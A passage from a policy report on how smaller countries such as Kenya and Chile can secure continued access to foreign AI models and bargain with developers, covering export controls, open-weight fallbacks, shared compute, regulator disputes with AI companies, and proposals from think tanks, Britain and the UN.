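A developer can also keep a model entirely for its own use. Other countries then lose the benefits but still face some of the risks. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, for example, was unreleased. Foreign customers cannot test such a model, and the summaries of internal-use risks that California requires are secret.

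### China's possible limits

China could restrict the supply of open-weight models. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). President Xi Jinping publicly supported open-source AI in a speech the same month. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, and concludes that China had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

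In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology or someone runs it on servers abroad. Days later, an account linked to state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of AI technology abroad, not that it is doing so now.

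The American order stopped use through an API, while the Chinese proposal would control the transfer of the model itself and leave APIs alone. The Nairobi firm could lose access to the closed model overnight. It would keep its downloaded model, but might never receive the next version or a correction.

### Guarantees of access

Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated access guarantees first in their list of protections. A guarantee from a developer covers the developer's own decisions, such as retiring a model early or leaving a small market. Only a promise from the US government would help against an order like the one in June. Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* that American and European officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that month, but that the United States made no commitment.

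A country could ask in advance for its hospitals to be put on a list of exempt users, like the one attached to the letter of 26 June. The list would protect them much less if the commerce secretary could still change it at any time. A better agreement would let hospitals keep using the model for 90 days after an order to withdraw access, unless using it was dangerous to patients.

A country may have to give a lot in return for guaranteed access. Chatham House mentions public data, energy resources and preferential treatment for companies as things it could offer, and warns that even close alignment with a superpower doesn't guarantee access in a crisis. A guarantee of access would help assure deployers that a model is safe only if it included information, such as the reason for a withdrawal. The letter of 12 June didn't give even Anthropic the details, so a hospital could not have learned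 from it whether Fable's earlier answers were a problem.

### Local computers

Running a model on computers in the country protects a clinic against a broken internet connection, a foreign cloud company closing its account, and some demands for patients' data. It would not have kept Fable available, because the order covered every destination. Moving a closed American model to a data centre in Nairobi changes little if the developer still needs an American licence to supply it.

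The firm therefore needs a model it may legally keep and the money to run it. Suppose a server with two 80-gigabyte processors costs $70,000 and lasts four years (both figures are invented). Before electricity and staff, that is about $1,460 a month, or $2,920 with a backup server. The API in the earlier example cost $2,000.

Local computers also depend on foreign chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to American decisions. Processors already installed would keep working after an export ban, but replacing or adding to them would be difficult. A firm that runs a model locally controls when the model changes, so its safety test results stay valid for longer, but it learns nothing new about how the developer trained the model.

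### Open-weight fallbacks

The firm could keep using the closed model and have an open-weight one ready in case it loses API access for any reason. Storing the files is cheap, but keeping enough computers free to run them at short notice is expensive.

Deployers that lose access to an American model can fall back on open-weight models, but the best of these are mostly Chinese. The University of Surrey notes that the United States has reportedly considered limiting its own use of Chinese models. If Washington persuaded its allies to do the same, it would control their access to both their main models and their fallback. Kenya might face less pressure than Britain, but a Kenyan hospital that depends on American donors could still have to comply.

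An open-weight fallback lets the firm keep operating if it loses access to its usual model, and gives it a fixed model that anyone can test. But open-weight models have weaker safeguards and don't receive corrections, so an untested copy may keep the clinics running while making them less safe.

### Pooled regional capacity

Several countries could share computers, data and testing, or even train a model together. A competitive model of their own would protect them if either superpower withdrew access to its models, but not if it cut off their supply of chips. This is also the only one of the five measures that could give them most of the information a foreign developer withholds, because they would choose the training data and see all the tests.

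Most countries without frontier developers cannot afford to build a frontier model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, keeping up with the leading developers becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year, and two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Brookings estimates that even a joint effort limited to industrial and physical AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The EU's July tender for up to seven large AI computing centres aims for about €30 billion of public and private money, roughly 5 per cent of what five American companies may spend in 2026 alone.

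Politics could also raise costs. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department that would tell partners in an American-led supply chain initiative that they cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The wording could cover a project unrelated to China. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

East African countries could start with a shared server for an existing open-weight model and a shared collection of medical cases in Swahili, which together would cost a tiny fraction of a training run. The server would keep a model available to clinics if a provider withdrew access to its own, and the clinics could use the cases to check the safety of any model they considered.

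### Software that can switch models

A firm can write its software so that it can switch models without a complete rebuild. This protects the firm if its supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or obeys an export order. It takes some extra programming, and the firm has to give up features that only one developer offers.

Being able to run the software on another model does not by itself make the replacement reliable, because the same instructions can produce different ratings. Suppose the clinics see 50 emergencies a day and the firm's usual model is unavailable for 19 days, about as long as Fable was, during which they see 950 emergencies. The usual model would have missed 5 per cent of them (about 48), nurses working alone would miss 6 per cent (57), and an untested replacement would miss 8 per cent (76). In that case, switching models would be worse than turning the assistant off.

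The firm can find this out beforehand by running its stored Swahili cases through the replacement. It should also give the nurses a paper procedure for days when neither model is good enough.

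## What bargaining power small jurisdictions have

Deploying countries can also block a developer's service or refuse to buy it. This is a weak threat from a small market, but it can be enough to obtain a document or a filter that the developer can easily provide. Since 2023, regulators in Italy, Brazil, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia have won such concessions from AI companies. But those disputes were about privacy and offensive content, not frontier dangers such as help with weapons.

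### When a developer gives in

A developer that thinks only about money will meet a demand when:

cost of complying < (revenue at risk × chance that the country carries out its threat) + expected cost of other countries copying the threat

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $20 million a year in a country like Kenya, and the government threatens to block its model for a year unless it meets a demand. The developer sees a 20 per cent chance that the government will carry out the threat, because a block would also hurt Kenyan firms and clinics. It puts the expected cost of other countries doing the same at $1 million. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of $5 million, and the developer should agree to any demand that would cost it less.

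If ten such countries make the same threat together, and the risk of copying also grows tenfold, refusing costs $50 million.

| Demand | Cost to the developer | One country | Ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send existing documents and name a contact | $0.2 million | Agrees | Agrees |
| Test the model in local languages and publish the error rates | $1 million | Agrees | Agrees |
| Build and maintain a filter for local languages | $8 million | Refuses | Agrees |
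| Delay the model worldwide by a month to retrain it | $300 million | Refuses | Refuses |

Documents are easy to provide because the developer usually has them already, and sending them to Kenya changes nothing for customers elsewhere. A filter takes more work, but the developer can switch it on for a single country. Retraining costs far more because the delay loses the developer sales in its largest markets. Only the risk of losing a very large market can outweigh that cost. If the developer earned $10 billion a year in the EU, even a 5 per cent chance of losing that revenue would mean an expected loss of $500 million a year.

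The ten countries also have to stay together. If the developer expects most of them to give up, it might put the chance of a joint block at 3 per cent and value the risk of copying at $1 million. Refusing would then cost only $7 million, and the countries would not get their filter.

If a developer agrees to one country's demand, other countries can make the same demand, just as they can copy a threat. A contact in Kenya may cost the developer $200,000, but if 50 more countries each wanted their own, it would pay another $10 million. It might refuse Kenya for that reason alone. Governments can make it easier for the developer to agree by accepting one shared contact and the same set of documents.

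Even a cheap demand can fail if the penalty is cheaper still, as with Korea's small fine for not appointing a local representative.

The condition is a simplification. A developer loses profit, not all of its revenue, and it may also care about its reputation or find a request reasonable. If it offers a free open-weight model, it may have no local revenue to lose. Kenya could forbid its clinics to use the model, but the ban might have little effect on the developer.

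### Five disputes

| Regulator and date | What it wanted | Concern | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, March 2023 | OpenAI to justify its use of personal data, inform people and check users' ages | Privacy, children | Switched ChatGPT off in Italy, then restored it on 28 April with new notices, an age check and a way to object |
| Brazil's data protection authority, July 2024 | Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts | Privacy | Withdrew its generative AI tools, then agreed to inform users and let them object; the authority lifted its ban on 30 August |
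| Italy's data protection authority, January 2025 | DeepSeek to explain what data it collected and where it stored them | Privacy | Replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it; the authority ordered a block |
| South Korea's privacy regulator, February 2025 | DeepSeek to follow Korean privacy law | Privacy | Suspended new downloads of its app, stopped sending users' requests to another Chinese company, and returned on 28 April |
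| Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | X and xAI to stop Grok from making sexual images of real people | Content | Restricted the image tools; both countries restored access |

The dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, moved fastest. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to the social network X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, and found their replies inadequate. Indonesia announced a block on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later (Ang 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*).

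On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing. That limit applied to all users, according to DW. X also stopped Grok from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January (Malay Mail's *Malaysia restores access to Grok after X rolls out added safety measures* (2026)). Its regulator relied on X's confirmation that the safeguards were in place and said it would keep monitoring the service, according to Bernama. Indonesia wanted a written plan first, and ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* describes a letter in which X Corp promised technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal rules and a procedure for incidents. The ministry began restoring access at the start of February and warned that it could block Grok again.

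It is hard to tell how much of this the two countries achieved by themselves. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, before either block. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January. California announced another on the day X changed the tool, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. X probably worried more about other countries copying the blocks than about losing revenue in Malaysia and Indonesia.

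The limit on editing also protected people in Kenya, whose government had done nothing to obtain it. The limit on generating images protected people only in countries that had banned such images. A government can therefore gain some protection just by passing a clear law that a company can build into its filters.

In 2023, OpenAI also faced the risk that other European authorities would copy Italy. They enforce the same data protection law, and several had started asking their own questions. OpenAI offered the new objection form to users across the EU, but it did not retrain its model.

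DeepSeek had less to lose in Italy because its app was free, and a block there could not stop anyone from downloading its models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the app was also free in Korea, where DeepSeek cooperated within weeks. DeepSeek later made a concession in Italy too, promising clearer warnings that its answers could be false, and the country's competition authority then closed a separate investigation in January 2026. Of all these concessions, this one comes closest to what a clinic needs, although a nurse can't learn from a general warning how often the model is wrong.

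Meta's response in Brazil should worry a health ministry. The company withdrew its AI tools while it negotiated, much as it withheld the image versions of Llama 3.2 from Europe. Brazilians could manage for a while without a sticker generator, but a clinic that relied on a model for triage would be in trouble within hours.

These disputes became public, so they may not be typical. Nobody else hears about it when a developer quietly answers or ignores a ministry's letter.

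### Chips: a threat too large to use

Some deploying countries can bargain with their role in the chip supply chain as well as with their own customers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, and Chatham House calls this a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. South Korea is a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Japan and its partners supply wafers, materials and production equipment.

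| Source of power | Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands | Kenya, Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply chain | Lithography, materials, production equipment, memory | Almost none, though Chile mines copper and lithium |
| Energy and sites | Good grids, but little cheap spare land or power | Geothermal power in Kenya and solar power in Chile, on much smaller grids |
| Public purchasing | Large budgets, and the EU market in the Dutch case | Small alone, more useful with neighbours |
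| Data and language | Factory data; Japanese and Korean expertise | Medical Swahili in Kenya; Chile's Spanish is less scarce |

A threat to stop supplying chip equipment is hard to believe because the supplies are worth so much. The Dutch government would be destroying the sales of one of its most valuable companies to get better safety documents. Suppose a halt to Dutch exports would cost American developers $50 billion, and they see one chance in 10,000 that the Netherlands would order it for that purpose. Their expected loss is $5 million, the same as in the example of a single small market.

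The dependence is also mutual. ASML's customers buy its machines partly to make chips that American companies design, and US export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. It would rather both sides held back because each needs the other.

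Small jurisdictions can more realistically trade with developers than threaten them. Chatham House suggests that countries offer developers a specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. A government negotiating such a deal could also ask for test results in its own language, which would add very little to the developer's costs.

### Power stations and building permits

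Energy is spread more widely than chip technology. In its analysis of what countries need for AI, Chatham House suggests that energy may give middle powers their greatest potential leverage, because the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the cost of running data centres. The United Arab Emirates used its energy, capital and location to get access to advanced American models and a huge data centre.

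Kenya would find this harder to copy. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre there that could eventually grow to one gigawatt, roughly two fifths of the country's peak demand. Kenya's geothermal power is attractive, but the country has little to spare, and a developer can serve Kenyan customers well from a data centre abroad.

Chile has shown that a permit can change what a large company builds. In 2024 an environmental court partly overturned the approval for a Google data centre in Santiago, and Google started a new design with a cooling system that used less water. But the dispute gave Chile no say over Google's models. A government that wants information about models would have to write that requirement into the agreement before it grants the permit.

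Offering a site can also be unpopular at home. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). A government has less to bargain with if a developer expects voters to stop the project.

### Buying together, and lending out Swahili

A small country can more believably threaten to withhold public purchases than to block a product. A ministry that declines to buy a product loses only that product, and it need not take a tool away from anyone. Suppose several East African health ministries plan to spend $5 million a year on a model, and the developer is 80 per cent sure that they will buy from a competitor if it refuses their conditions. Refusing would then cost the developer an expected $4 million, the same as the direct loss from a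 20 per cent chance of being shut out of the entire $20 million market.

Brookings proposes binding agreements in which governments commit to buying from one another's suppliers, to give those suppliers reliable customers, especially in hospitals, power grids and other critical services. Chatham House suggests that countries use the same procurement standards and bargain with AI companies together. The East African ministries have few model developers of their own to buy from, so a common set of conditions would be easier to start with than purchase commitments. They would still have to agree on which languages to test and who pays when one of them wants to leave.

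Kenya's best bargaining asset may be its clinicians' knowledge. UNESCO counts more than 200 million Swahili speakers, and a developer that wants them as customers has to find out whether its model can correctly interpret how they describe an illness. A few thousand real cases, rated by experienced clinicians and with names removed, would be difficult for a company in California to produce on its own.

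Kenya should be careful about how it trades these cases. If it hands over all of them, the developer no longer needs Kenya and might train on them, and later tests would then measure memory rather than skill. A Kenyan university could instead keep the cases, run each new model on them and report the model's errors to the developer, on condition that the university can publish the error rates. The developer would get a test it cannot easily make itself, and the Nairobi firm would get the error rate it has been missing.

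In September 2026, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic that sets up a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). The framework would be a natural place for Kenya to propose a Swahili test, which it could do without giving anything up.

The American government may have its own reasons to listen to countries without frontier developers. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, argues that the United States needs relationships with emerging African markets to carry out its global AI plans and should begin with Kenya. But a valuable partner does not automatically get better documents from an AI company, so Kenyan negotiators would have to ask for them specifically.

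African governments could also agree on terms for their data before developers ask for it. Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that a new Africa-wide council will advise them on subjects including local languages and data ownership. The council can only advise, but if its advice led several countries to license their data on the same conditions, a developer could not simply take its offer to the neighbour with the weakest rules.

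### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

A developer under pressure abroad can ask its own government for help. Brookings says that if other countries built up AI capacity together, the US government might attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the rules for cloud services, use security relationships to discourage participation, or impose measures on semiconductors under its trade law. This kind of pressure can work quickly. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies hours before the first payments were due, after President Donald Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

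In the invented example, American pressure might reduce the chance that Kenya carries out its threat from 20 to 5 per cent. Refusing would then cost the developer $2 million instead of $5 million. Kenya could still expect to get the documents and the language tests. The pressure matters more for expensive demands, which are also the ones a developer would take to the White House.

The United States is also organising countries around its supply chains through Pax Silica, an initiative that began in December 2025 and covers minerals, chips, computing and AI models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July, and it grew from 29 members to 38 within weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*).

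The State Department has drafted a letter against "duplicative initiatives" to stop countries from joining both. It is addressed to the 35 governments that signed an American statement on AI in June and contains the warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

As of August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both the American and Chinese AI initiatives. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan also has large reserves of critical minerals, which give Washington a reason to keep it in the American initiative. Kenya has less to offer and would take a bigger risk by joining both.

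An exclusive choice would weaken every member's bargaining position, because a customer who cannot go to a competitor has little leverage. If the rule extended to Chinese open-weight models, it could also directly hurt a hospital that might need one as a fallback. However, the draft concerns membership of initiatives, and downloading a model does not make a hospital a member.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed another Pax Silica document, the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026),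 but did not specify how they would carry out these plans. A signatory could use the adoption group to propose that developers share test results with hospitals, but no African or Latin American country signed.

### Leicht's case against pressure

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks deploying countries should give up trying to control how American companies develop their models. Leicht's argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* is partly about power. A foreign rule can work while few politicians are paying attention, as European data protection law did at first. But AI is now a central political issue, and if a European rule becomes a real burden, developers can get the American government to resist it. Leicht also doubts that the EU's safety rules for frontier models make developers disclose enough beyond what California requires to justify the effort.

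Leicht also objects that such attempts do harm. They lead Americans to see AI safety as a foreign project to restrain American companies. The government making the attempt also uses its limited influence on a global cause when it could be protecting its own citizens. People who understand AI risks then lose credibility on questions where a government might listen to them, such as defending hospitals against cyberattacks or preparing for the loss of jobs and tax revenue.

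Leicht's alternative, in *Import Imperatives*, is a set of long-term agreements between governments and developers, with guarantees that private firms can use too. Leicht distinguishes three risks for an importer. A supplier may raise prices or reduce quality, which a country can counter by keeping its software compatible with several models. A supplier may also run short of computing power and serve its own market first, so the importer should buy from providers in several places. Finally, a supplier may cut the country off completely. Leicht accepts that nobody can fully insure against this, but recommends secure national computers for the most sensitive uses and an allied developer, perhaps Mistral, as a fallback.

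The disputes with regulators support much of this argument. They led to notices, filters and forms, but none made a developer change how it assesses the dangers of a frontier model. Canada's tax also fits the argument. The evidence on the EU is incomplete because nobody has yet seen what happens when the AI Office orders a large American company to do something expensive.

Leicht's argument is much weaker against the demands that matter most to a clinic. A company can publish error rates in Swahili, give notice before it changes a model, or report a dangerous fault without developing its models differently. These demands help a country govern deployment, which Leicht wants it to do.

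Schwab and colleagues agree with Leicht that these states, acting individually, cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers. They think such states can build the practical systems that support international agreements, and can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for an agreement. For example, a national contact for incident reports is useful even if the great powers never agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

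Chatham House has more confidence in cooperation, because a group of countries can share warnings and negotiate as a bloc. The group can offer developers the customer trust and stable market they want. Cooperation works best where members gain from being honest with one another. They have little reason to hide news of a fault, but each member of a joint boycott is tempted to make a private deal.

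The research group Forethought favours a much tougher approach. It argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, and that they should demand equal access to frontier AI in return for chips, data-centre sites, investment and diplomatic support. To make this demand credible, they would have to be willing to sell chips and equipment to China if Washington refused. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments currently consider. It has in mind countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which have something to withhold. Kenya could also threaten to turn to China, but Washington would lose much less if it did.

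Leicht and Forethought both want countries to build leverage and use it to secure access, but they disagree about whether an open threat would make the United States negotiate or retaliate. The Pax Silica letter suggests that at least some officials in Washington would treat a move towards China as a reason to exclude a country, though nobody has tested this with a supplier as important as ASML or South Korea's memory makers.

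### What Britain and the UN have proposed

Two proposals from November 2026 could give deploying countries some of these things without their having to negotiate with each developer separately. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

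Disclosure and independent checks would help a clinic most, if the results reach it. Kenya and Chile are not G20 members, but Kenya could work through the African Union, which is a member, and Chile could ask Brazil to raise its concerns. The two countries might propose that when a developer reports a serious fault, every government whose public services use the model gets the warning at the same time as G20 members. Under a compact that only the largest economies could use, clinics in Nairobi would have to wait for someone else to pass on the warning.

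UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). At the UN, Kenya and Chile would take part in their own right. This matters because no African country helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, as Schwab and colleagues point out, although five Latin American states did.

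An independent body could check developers' claims and publish the results for countries that cannot afford an institute like Britain's. But Leicht is probably right that the UN could not impose this on the United States or China if either refused. A smaller request, for a public register of known faults by model, version and language, would have a better chance. Developers could fill it in from records they already keep, and a firm in Nairobi could read it without anyone's permission.
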